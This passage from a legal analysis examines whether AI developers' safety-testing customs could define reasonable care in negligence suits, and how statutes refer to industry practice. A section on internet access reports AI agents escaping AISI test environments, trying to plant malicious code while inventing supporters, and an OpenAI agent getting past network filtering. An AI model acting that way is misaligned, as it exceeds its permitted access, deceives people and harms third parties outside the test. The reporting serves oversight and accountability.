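The conclusions do not necessarily conflict, because the models are different. But a witness who had read all five reports could not tell a jury how developers customarily test for biological misuse.

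Two developers may run the same test differently. Anthropic and Meta both used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anthropic gave its model ten tries at each of 35 challenges and reported how often a single try succeeded. Meta reported results for one try and for larger numbers of tries, up to 30. OpenAI allowed twelve tries on its own hacking challenges.

The number of tries can matter more than the choice of challenge. Suppose a model solves a certain challenge on one try in ten, and each try is independent. Its chance of solving the challenge at least once in *n* tries is

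1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once is 72% in 12 tries and 96% in 30. Criminals can usually try as often as they like, so the higher figures may be closer to the real danger. If there is no custom about the number of tries, two experts can disagree about whether the same model is weak or dangerous, and both can say they followed industry practice.

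Developers also differ on how much help from a model is too much. In the frameworks that METR quoted, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The Abu Dhabi company G42's threshold concerned help to someone with only introductory biology experience. A model that could help a science graduate but not a beginner build a weapon would cross Anthropic's threshold and might not cross G42's. Microsoft rated help for the graduate "High" and help for a low-skilled person "Critical".

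Developers agree least on what to do after testing. METR counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Its experts also found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions.

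OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its highest threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical". With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. This first case does not yet establish a custom, though other developers may come to do the same.

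Custom is most useful to a plaintiff suing a developer that ran no safety test. It is much less useful against a developer that ran a poor test, or that ran a good one and released the model despite the problems it found.

### What competitors can find out

Large developers would find it hard to claim that they did not know what their competitors test for, because these companies publish system cards and several use the same outside testers. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, evaluated recent models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested models for OpenAI and Meta.

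Companies disclose less about how outside testers work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its own staff were using the model widely. Meta said its outside tests finished before broad internal use, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave their testers at most three weeks of continuous access. Both offered them payment that did not depend on the results, and both kept the final say over what they wrote about the findings in their own reports. An expert could truthfully testify that these four companies use outside testers, but the jury might assume the testing was more independent than it was.

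OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that goes further, in which assessors from Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations work inside the company. OpenAI set out rules for handling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If other developers adopt similar arrangements, the figure in the last row of the index may rise above zero.

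Competitors may also be unable to tell whether a company tested a particular product. In February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google was asked whether it had published any new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional safety evaluations.

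Google may well have tested the update properly, but its competitors had only the spokesperson's statement as evidence. The episode also shows a gap in the supposed custom, because developers can all agree that they test new models before release and still disagree about when an update makes a model new.

### Can so few companies have a custom?

The cases on custom do not set a minimum number of firms, but a custom is harder to prove in a small trade, partly because the result depends so much on which firms are counted. Five of the nine companies in the index reported biology tests. If the trade includes only the companies in the index that have published frameworks, all five of its members did. A defendant that skipped the tests would therefore want the trade to include DeepSeek and Mistral, which the plaintiff would want to exclude.

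The plaintiff has the better argument if the defendant's model is among the most capable. The Restatement (Second) refers to the customs of others in like circumstances, and the main reason for these tests is that stronger models can do more damage. The institute itself kept DeepSeek in the index even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. A much weaker model can do less damage, so a small company that trains one should not have to match OpenAI's testing merely because both companies train language models.

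A custom among so few companies is also fragile. If one of the nine changes its practice, the share of companies following the custom moves by 11 percentage points. If one of the four that use outside testers stops, a quarter of the evidence for that practice disappears. In a trade with hundreds of firms, one firm's change would barely affect the share.

The companies' testing practices are not fully independent. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all used the same set of virology problems, and Google DeepMind used METR's software to run its AI-research tests. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a custom than if each company had made the same choices separately.

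If three or four companies run a test, that is enough to show that the test is practical. A custom among so few companies is therefore stronger evidence against a developer that ignores it than for one that follows it.

A custom of safety testing may become easier to establish with time. Doctors had used X-rays for more than 25 years before the Kansas court required one for a broken thigh, while the first AI safety framework dates only from September 2023.

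### Internet access during tests

Testers had a common practice on whether to connect a model to the internet during a test, and a sensible reason for it. The practice still went wrong, which makes this a hard case for using custom as the standard.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that AI agents had left a test exercise and taken action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the exercise as a security challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, and agents left the exercise in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented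 people to support the change. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to learn what a capable attacker could do with the model. A test without internet access can underestimate an agent that would normally download tools. AISI wrote that open access was "standard in our cyber testing" and that its configuration choices had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations".

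A lawyer could cite AISI's statement as very clear evidence of a custom, though AISI had an obvious reason to mention that others did the same. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives the statement some support. It reported that models from both companies had recently hacked into real organisations and websites during standard testing before release. These incidents prove that the models reached the internet, but not that the companies meant them to.

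Practice also varied by type of test. In the reports that the Future of Life Institute compared, Google DeepMind let its agents search the web during cyber tests but left out two AI-research tasks because they required internet access. Meta ran its sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without outside tools, while OpenAI gave agents a browser for some protein tasks. AISI already restricted network access in all its other evaluations. At most, then, there was a custom of allowing open internet access in cyber tests.

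Even that custom would be poor evidence that open access was safe. Testers adopted it to avoid underestimating a model's abilities, not to protect bystanders. The experience behind it also came from weaker models. AISI had judged the danger to outsiders acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

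OpenAI had a related problem in September, but during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent practising search tasks. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and tested its defences. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training ran without live internet access.

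OpenAI already had a rule against live internet access during training before September, at least for the run that caused the pause, but its filtering failed to enforce the rule. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was also strengthening network controls to separate its riskier work from the internet. OpenAI's training rule does not settle what AISI should have done, because a company that keeps its training offline can still connect a finished model to the internet for a cyber test.

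One company's change does not alter what most companies do, and its competitors may not follow. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and added monitoring that raised the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20%. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In late September, OpenAI described its new guidelines for training as "best practices", which may be accurate even if most companies do not follow them.

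The change can still affect what counts as reasonable care. OpenAI's offline training could be evidence that the precaution is practical, as one tugboat line's use of radios was in *The T.J. Hooper*. AISI's new controls could be similar evidence in a case about testing.

Suppose two developers each run a cyber test, one in June 2026 and the other in December. Each connects a model to the open internet without monitoring it, and each model damages a real company's website. The first developer can call witnesses to say that testers commonly worked this way and had not expected an agent to attack strangers. The second may still be able to prove that most developers allow open access. But the jury will also hear that AISI had published its account of the July incident months before the second test, and will want to know why nobody monitored the model.

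## Testing practice as evidence in lawsuits over AI

A judge decides whether jurors may hear evidence of a safety-testing custom, even a well-established one, and the decision often depends on what the evidence is meant to prove. A developer might use its competitors' testing practices to show that it was careful, or to show that nobody yet knew of a better test. Dates matter much more to the second argument because it concerns what was known at the time.

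### What 107 decisions can show

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts handle such evidence by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for American decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" near words like "liability". They read the results and kept 107 that discussed standards in a relevant way, many of them about physical products such as ladders, forklifts and cars. Standards rarely decided a case in either direction, and the main exceptions were cases where a statute gave compliance special weight.

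The search covered only reported cases, so it missed disputes that settled or ended in a verdict without a published opinion. The paper also calls for some caution because ChatGPT wrote the first draft. Hurwitz and Lu first gave it their case summaries and outlines and asked it to look for more patterns. They also asked it whether it was making anything up and told it that at least one citation was wrong.

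The article still contains some mistakes. One footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Insurance*, which appears to merge two cases that the article cites elsewhere. Another presents "collective and cumulative learning" as a quotation from *The T.J. Hooper*, but Hand's opinion does not contain the phrase. The main finding remains believable because it agrees with the Restatements and cases such as *Trimarco v. Klein*. But a lawyer should read any of the 107 opinions before relying on the survey's description of it.

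### Getting an expert past the judge

Jurors would normally learn how developers test their models from expert witnesses. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to exclude expert testimony that is irrelevant or unreliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge can consider whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether others in the field accept it.

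Mentioning a standard does not by itself make an expert reliable. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which the judge excluded an expert's opinion about warnings because the expert had cited a safety standard without applying it. In another case, the judge doubted that the standards body had ever adopted the rule the expert attributed to it. An expert who cites no standard can often still testify, but the other side can ask about the omission in front of the jury.

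An expert on AI testing will often have no standard that fits. In *Jaycox v. Terex*, as Hurwitz and Lu describe it, the court let an expert use "equivalent" standards from elsewhere and left the jury to decide how much weight to give them. An AI expert might similarly borrow standards from cybersecurity. She could also compare system cards, although she would learn little from them about methods the companies kept private.

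A judge can exclude even reliable evidence if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, a company wanted to use an engineering standard for hammers to argue that the injured man had misused his hammer. The court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought he was required to follow it. An AI developer could face the same objection if it blamed a hospital for ignoring a voluntary guide to computer security.

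### What was possible and what was known

A standard published after an accident can help prove that a precaution was possible beforehand. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (Bye, 2008), a carpenter named Doyle Sappington was using a scissor lift, a mobile platform raised by folding supports, in a Kansas City parking garage. He reversed into a hole with the platform about 26 feet up, and the lift tipped over. He died of his injuries.

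Skyjack made the lift in 1995. Its next model, from 1997, had bars near the ground that stopped the lift from dropping far into a hole. In 1999 a new industry standard required lifts to stay upright when driven into a hole with a four-inch drop. The trial judge would not let the family's expert rely on this standard, because Skyjack could not have followed a standard that did not exist when it made the lift.

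The appeals court reversed. It agreed that the 1999 standard could not show the state of the art in 1995, but the family was using it to help prove that the newer design was feasible and would have prevented the accident. The standard required a test with 850 pounds on the platform, nearly three times the load in the garage, so a lift that passed would probably have stayed upright there. Other evidence addressed the gap between 1995 and 1999. A competitor had been fitting similar protection since 1987, and Skyjack had discussed the need for it in its own memos in January 1995.

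A later standard is much weaker evidence of an earlier custom. It can show that a precaution works, and if the technology has changed little, the precaution was probably possible a few years earlier. But it does not show that companies were taking the precaution at the time, and a standards body may write a rule because most companies were not already doing what it requires.

Whether a later AI testing standard is evidence of what a developer could have done earlier depends on the precaution it requires. Giving a model 30 tries at a task instead of one requires no new invention, so a 2027 standard that demanded it would be good evidence that a developer could have done it in 2026. A standard that required testing by an AI agent as capable as the best of 2027 would not be, because no such agent might have existed in 2026.

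A plaintiff also has to show when the defendant knew, or should have known, about a defect. In *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation* (Irving, 2002), a circuit breaker made in 1974 failed to trip, and a shop in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, caught fire in 1993. Mississippi law required the shop's owner to prove that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, about the defect. His expert, Mark Halpin, relied on a 1980 engineering standard that discussed the problem. Halpin explained that the standard was revised every five years and that work on it would have ended by about mid-1978, so he dated the start of that work to 1973, the year before the breaker was made.

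The Mississippi Court of Appeals was not persuaded, because knowing how often engineers revise a standard does not establish what an earlier version contained. On the last day of trial, the owner's side produced a 1975 version with the relevant wording, but the judge excluded it because they had not disclosed it in time. The appeals court added that even this version would not necessarily have shown what the industry knew in 1974. The court did not need that point to decide the case, but the reasoning is sound.

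AI changes a lot in a year, so the same gap could matter more. But a plaintiff suing a developer should have better records than Halpin did, because system cards, research papers and versions of safety frameworks usually carry dates. If a rival reported in February that its model did far better at hacking when given repeated tries, a developer that released a model in March would struggle to argue that nobody knew about the effect.

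If a developer improves its testing after an accident, federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use the improvement to prove negligence or a defect, since that would punish companies for fixing problems. But if the developer claims that better testing was impossible, the plaintiff can use the improvement to show that it was possible.

### The company's own words

A developer's own safety framework may be the most specific standard in a lawsuit against it. Violating the framework seldom decides the case, but Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts decision for the point that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence if it increases the risk. For example, a developer that promises two hacking tests and runs only one has broken its promise, but it has not increased the risk if the second test would only have repeated the first.

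A plaintiff might go further and argue that the framework created a legal duty to carry out the tests. To find such a duty, courts typically require proof that somebody relied on the promise or that the company increased the danger. A hospital patient has probably never read a safety framework, so the patient would have to prove increased danger. A business that chose the model because of the framework would have a better argument that it relied on the promise.

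Private documents can matter as much as published ones. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck*, according to Hurwitz and Lu, a manufacturer's internal references to certain safety standards suggested that it considered them relevant, even though whether they formally applied was in dispute. Similarly, emails in which a developer's engineers compare their tests with a rival's could make it hard for the developer to argue later that the rival's tests were irrelevant to its own model.

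Evidence about testing standards can also reach a jury because of a company's advertising. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, the court allowed expert opinion that a company had promoted its product as meeting safety standards without testing whether it did. The standards were useful there for checking whether the company's claim was true. An AI developer that advertises "thorough testing by independent experts" may therefore have to show who the experts were and what they tested, regardless of what its competitors do.

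Following industry standards can still save a company money if it loses a lawsuit. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts generally refuse to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, when the defendant complied with those standards. A developer whose testing was normal but inadequate might therefore have to compensate the patient but not pay punitive damages.

### When the product is on trial

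In a negligence case, the jury judges how the company behaved, but strict product liability is supposed to concern the product. A seller that exercised "all possible care" can still owe compensation for an injury caused by a defective product, so it is not obvious why the jury should hear that the seller was as careful as its competitors.

Pennsylvania's highest court considered whether a manufacturer can defend a product's design by showing that it met safety standards in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023). Michael Sullivan was working on a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed and he fell through. He argued that the design was defective because a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold met federal workplace-safety rules and an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard, but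 the trial judge excluded this evidence.

The jurors still asked whether the federal workplace-safety agency inspected every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the lawyers covered its certification stickers with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In Pennsylvania, a plaintiff can prove a design defect under a risk-utility test by showing that the likelihood and seriousness of harm outweigh the cost of precautions. The test resembles Hand's formula for negligence, but Mundy wrote that it applies to the product's characteristics, not the manufacturer's conduct. Compliance with a standard shows only that some organisation would approve of the product, but evidence of the features that made it compliant is "presumably admissible".

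The ruling carries less weight than Hurwitz and Lu suggest, because they present it as the court's holding without mentioning that only three of the six justices joined Mundy's opinion. Justice Donohue (2023) supplied the fourth vote but thought the record was too thin to settle the legal question, partly because the manufacturer had never given the trial judge the standards themselves. But Pennsylvania courts have excluded evidence of this kind since a 1987 decision, so a defendant there is still unlikely to be able to use it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, only one other state takes the same position.

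Elsewhere, juries in design cases can often hear evidence that a company complied with industry custom, sometimes only for a limited purpose. In *Kim v. Toyota*, as Hurwitz and Lu explain, California's highest court allowed evidence of industry custom to help show whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost, but the manufacturer could not use it to argue that it had done nothing wrong.

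Under the Pennsylvania rule, an AI developer could probably not defend a model's design by telling jurors that it had run the same evaluations as its rivals, but it could probably tell them that the model refused 98 of 100 requests for malicious software, since that describes the model. This distinction between a test and its result seems sensible when the victim is a stranger, because the refusal rate is better evidence of the danger than the fact that other companies measured it too.

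A claim of compliance with a standard also deserves scrutiny. Donohue's example was ANSI's standards for ladders. A trade body of ladder manufacturers and suppliers paid for them, although no interest group could hold more than a third of the seats on the committee that wrote them. The standards reflected existing designs, and each manufacturer checked its own ladders. Donohue asked whether such a standard might be "nothing more than an imprimatur on industry custom". A court could ask the same about an AI standard based on what developers already do, particularly if they also certify their own compliance.

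All this assumes that an AI model counts as a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reported that the most common answer seemed to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. Developers can argue that a model they run on their own computers and update constantly is a service. Plaintiffs can reply that people buy and use it much like any other consumer product.

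### The AI lawsuits so far

A ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave plaintiffs some encouragement on that point. The wrongful-death suit concerned a teenager's relationship with an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. The plaintiff alleged that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had failed to build in protections. In May 2025 a federal court declined to treat the chatbot's output as categorically protected speech and allowed the main claims to continue.

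The court decided only whether the case could go forward, not whether the company had tested its chatbot properly. Hurwitz and Lu note that news reports in January 2026 described settlements in *Garcia* and related suits, on undisclosed terms and subject to court approval. A settlement may lead a company to change its practices, but it gives other courts no ruling on what those practices should have been.

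*Raine v. OpenAI* involves testing more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in a California court in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week so that it could launch ahead of Google.

If the Raines can prove this, they can measure OpenAI against its own plan rather than industry custom. OpenAI could still argue that the original schedule was more cautious than necessary. The Raines would also have to show that longer testing would have found the problem that contributed to their son's death. That would be easier if the missing weeks were meant for testing long conversations with vulnerable users than if they were meant for testing biological misuse.

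*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash involving the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla wanted to cite a written standard, the classification of automated driving published by the engineering society SAE, to show that its system was "level 2" and required the driver's constant supervision. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the classification as unfairly prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

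The SAE levels classify driving systems by how much of the driving they do and don't specify how thoroughly a company should test them. Even so, the standard helped Tesla argue that the driver was responsible, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the car could do. AI developers could face a similar dispute over the word "agent" if a product with that name still needs someone to check its work.

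State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. A state that sues under consumer-protection law can often seek penalties or a court order without showing that a particular person was physically injured. In such a suit, a company's public statements about its testing may matter more than whether its competitors tested the same way.

None of these private suits has produced a ruling on how much safety testing a frontier developer owes the public, so for now lawyers have to argue from cases about lifts, scaffolds and circuit breakers.

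### Should negligence be the rule?

Negligence covers far more situations than product liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask an unreleased model to create a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. The developer has not sold anyone a defective product, but it may have been careless. Negligence could also apply if a developer let thieves steal a model, or released one whose safeguards anybody could remove. A rule based on reasonable care can also change with the technology, without new legislation.

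Negligence also takes account of benefits to other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn the developer $10 million and benefit everyone else by $50 million, but would cause $20 million in expected harm even after every sensible test. If the developer had to pay for all harm regardless of care, it would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would cancel the release, although society would have been $40 million better off with it. Under negligence, a careful developer would not have to pay for that harm, so it would release the model.

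The argument depends on the size of the benefits. If they were worth only $5 million to others, the release would leave society $5 million worse off, but the developer would still earn its $10 million. A jury could decide that releasing the model at all was careless, but a plaintiff would find it easier to point to a missing test than to prove that the whole project was a mistake. In the first case, the people who bore the $20 million in harm would receive nothing, and it is hard to justify that to them by pointing to everyone else's gains.

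If developers were liable for harm regardless of how careful they were, juries would at least not have to judge the quality of their testing. American law imposes this kind of liability for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. But courts rarely add activities to this list, and they usually do not apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

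Deciding a product liability claim would be no easier for a jury than deciding whether the developer should have run another test. Under a risk-utility test, jurors still have to decide how likely the harm was and whether a safer design was practical. They would need experts to explain how a model could refuse more of the dangerous requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

Jurors may also give an official-looking standard more weight than it deserves. The questions in *Sullivan* suggest that they look for an authority to tell them whether something is safe. A judge can explain that a standard is only evidence, but a long dispute about who wrote it may distract jurors from the injury. Donohue thought a judge could exclude a standard for that reason, especially when the product was simple. But AI models are complex, and a court that excluded every difficult standard might leave jurors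 with no way to choose between two confident experts.

Juries are better used to decide disputes that experts have made understandable. Jurors who could not design an evaluation for malicious software can still follow an expert who explains why one try is too few. Such explanations don't help much when two good experts disagree about a test whose value nobody has measured.

Van der Merwe and colleagues defend tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, only as a supplement to regulation, and would probably pick regulation if forced to choose. Victims may never learn that AI was involved in their injury, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Lawsuits are also slow, and most claims settle, as *Garcia* reportedly did. These are strong reasons not to rely on negligence alone, particularly for disasters, but they don't justify abolishing it for smaller harms that a developer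 can pay for.

They also write that failing to follow widely used safety standards "will often lead a court to decide" that a company was careless. This is more favorable to plaintiffs than Hurwitz and Lu's finding that noncompliance is rarely enough. Both could be right if the plaintiff also explains why the standard fits the case and how following it would have prevented the injury.

### The hospital case in seven questions

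Hurwitz and Lu use their survey to derive seven questions that a court is likely to ask about a standard. Suppose, for example, that in March 2026 a developer releases a model after giving it one try at each of 40 hacking challenges. The developer promises "repeated attempts" in its safety framework, and three of its four closest rivals allow ten tries.

In June a criminal uses the model to write malicious software, which shuts down hospital equipment and injures a patient. In October a standards body publishes a voluntary standard that calls for 30 tries. The patient sues, and both sides have something to say on each question:

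| Question | The patient's answer | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Negligence, so the jury should hear how rivals test; also a defective design | The model is a service, so only negligence can apply |
| What is the standard offered to prove? | Ten tries were normal and 30 were possible | A different method is not a careless one |
| Where does it come from? | Rivals' practice, the developer's own promise and an independent committee | Three companies' habits, a vague promise and a voluntary document |
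| Does it fit this company and this risk? | The rivals' models are as capable, and the tests concern hacking | The challenges involve websites, not hospital equipment |
| Is the timing right? | Rivals used ten tries before March; the October standard only shows what was feasible | The October standard came seven months after the release |
| Is the expert reliable? | The expert tested the March version and published the method | The expert had months to find the right prompts, knowing what the criminal did |
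| Is it more than evidence? | No statute protects a developer for testing the way this one did | No statute required ten tries or 30 |

The patient has the better argument on most of these points. The rivals' practice existed before the release, concerned the right kind of danger and was stricter than the developer's own. The broken promise of "repeated attempts" makes the single try look worse. In a state such as Pennsylvania, the patient would want to keep the negligence claim, because a jury considering only the design might hear much less about how other companies test.

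The developer's best chance is causation. Suppose one of the 40 challenges closely resembled the attack, and the patient's expert finds that the model solves it on 5% of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that a test would have revealed the ability is:

| Tries allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |

The patient has to show that a proper test would more likely than not have exposed the danger. Ten tries, the custom among the developer's rivals, would have had only a 40% chance of exposing it. If the jury decides that reasonable care meant matching the rivals, the developer was careless but may still win, because ten tries probably would have missed the danger. If reasonable care meant 30 tries, the chance rises above 50% and the patient can meet the requirement.

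The patient therefore has to argue that the rivals were too lax as well. The October standard shows that 30 tries were practical, but it can't prove that anyone expected so many in March. The low cost of more testing is a stronger argument. At $50 a try, ten tries at each of the 40 challenges cost $20,000 and 30 tries cost $60,000. The extra $40,000 would have nearly doubled the chance of finding an ability that could shut down a hospital, and Hand's formula would support spending it.

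The patient must still prove that the developer would have acted on the result. It would be useful evidence if the developer had promised in its framework to delay any model with this ability. The jury would have to guess what the developer would have done if the framework committed it only to "consider appropriate measures."

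## Statutes, codes and pledges that refer to industry practice

In the hospital case, the developer's written promise of "repeated attempts" at each hacking challenge was only evidence. A statute can make such a promise a legal duty, even if the legislators know nothing about hacking challenges.

Legislators can require a company to publish its own rules and follow them, or to consider industry best practice. They can also presume that anyone who meets a recognised standard has complied with the law, or grant a safe harbour to anyone who follows a named standard. Each technique leaves most of the rule-writing to others. Recent AI laws in California, New York, Illinois, Texas and the EU together use all four.

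| Law | What it relies on | Who writes the content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer's own framework, which must cover best practice | The developer | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | The developer, and possibly a state agency | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | A similar framework, with yearly audits | The developer | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
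| Texas's AI governance act | A safe harbour for following a recognised risk framework | Often NIST, a federal agency | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A code of practice until standards exist | Independent experts, later standards bodies | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A presumption of conformity | European standards bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

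### Rules that developers write for themselves

Section 22757.12 of California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

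The act lists ten subjects that the framework must address and leaves nearly everything else to the developer. For example, the developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the act sets no minimum number of evaluators or weeks of testing. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

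A developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. A company can therefore give up uplift trials without anyone's permission, though it must explain the decision publicly, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later read the explanation to a jury.

New York now has nearly the same law as California. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's act, and she signed the amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

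The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies whole paragraphs from California's law but changes some important words. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A promise only to "consider appropriate measures" might be enough in California but too vague in New York. New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act, so it may eventually write some of what developers now write for themselves.

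Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of California's SB 53 that would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, giving the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final act left out the audit requirement.

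According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the Illinois auditor must evaluate whether the developer complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. An auditor who checked only compliance would have to pass a developer that promised one try at each hacking challenge and made one try. Looking for gaps could go further, but the auditor would need some idea of what a complete framework contains, and would probably get it from other developers' frameworks. Industry custom would then influence the audit even though the statute never mentions it.

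Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". That is probably right about paperwork, since a developer will want to publish one framework for the whole country. It is less true of testing, because two developers can comply while promising very different tests. The states' agreement is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, since New York and Illinois both worked from California's text.

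### The best practice of the industry

SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act does not require developers to adopt any of these, so a developer could arguably comply by writing that it reviews them each year and adopts those it finds useful. When publishing a report on a new model, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in what it discloses.

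Developers also play a large part in writing these practices. Hurwitz and Lu point to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose top priority includes identifying best practices for frontier AI safety. Its members can agree on a practice and then describe in their frameworks how they follow it.

The act doesn't define "consensus". In the hospital example, three of the developer's four closest rivals allowed ten tries at each challenge. The Attorney General could call that a consensus, and the developer could answer that there is no consensus when companies do different things. The requirement therefore helps least with methods and thresholds, where developers agree least and most need guidance.

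In its one official statement about custom, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made the creation, use and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice", although not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word. A plaintiff suing a company with no framework could quote both. The finding wouldn't help a plaintiff who claims that a developer tested badly, because it concerns publishing a document.

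### Presumption of conformity in the EU

European law gives written standards more force. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, as Hurwitz and Lu quote it, a system or model that meets a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

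Suppose the act requires a medical AI system to be accurate, and a harmonised standard explains how to measure accuracy. A company that follows the standard does not have to persuade regulators that its method is good. The standard is voluntary, so a company may use a different method, but it then has to prove that the method satisfies the act, which can be expensive.

Committees of engineers, many of them from industry, write most of the detail in the standards. If they write down only what their employers already do, following existing practice becomes the easiest way to comply with the law. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference to a standard if it thinks the standard falls short of the act.

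Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Until a harmonised standard covers these models, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

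The code treats best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond those methods. If published research shows that 30 tries reveal abilities that ten tries miss, then 30 may be the state of the art even if every developer stops at ten. Under the code, a developer isn't excused for falling behind just because the whole industry has, which is consistent with Learned Hand's view of negligence.

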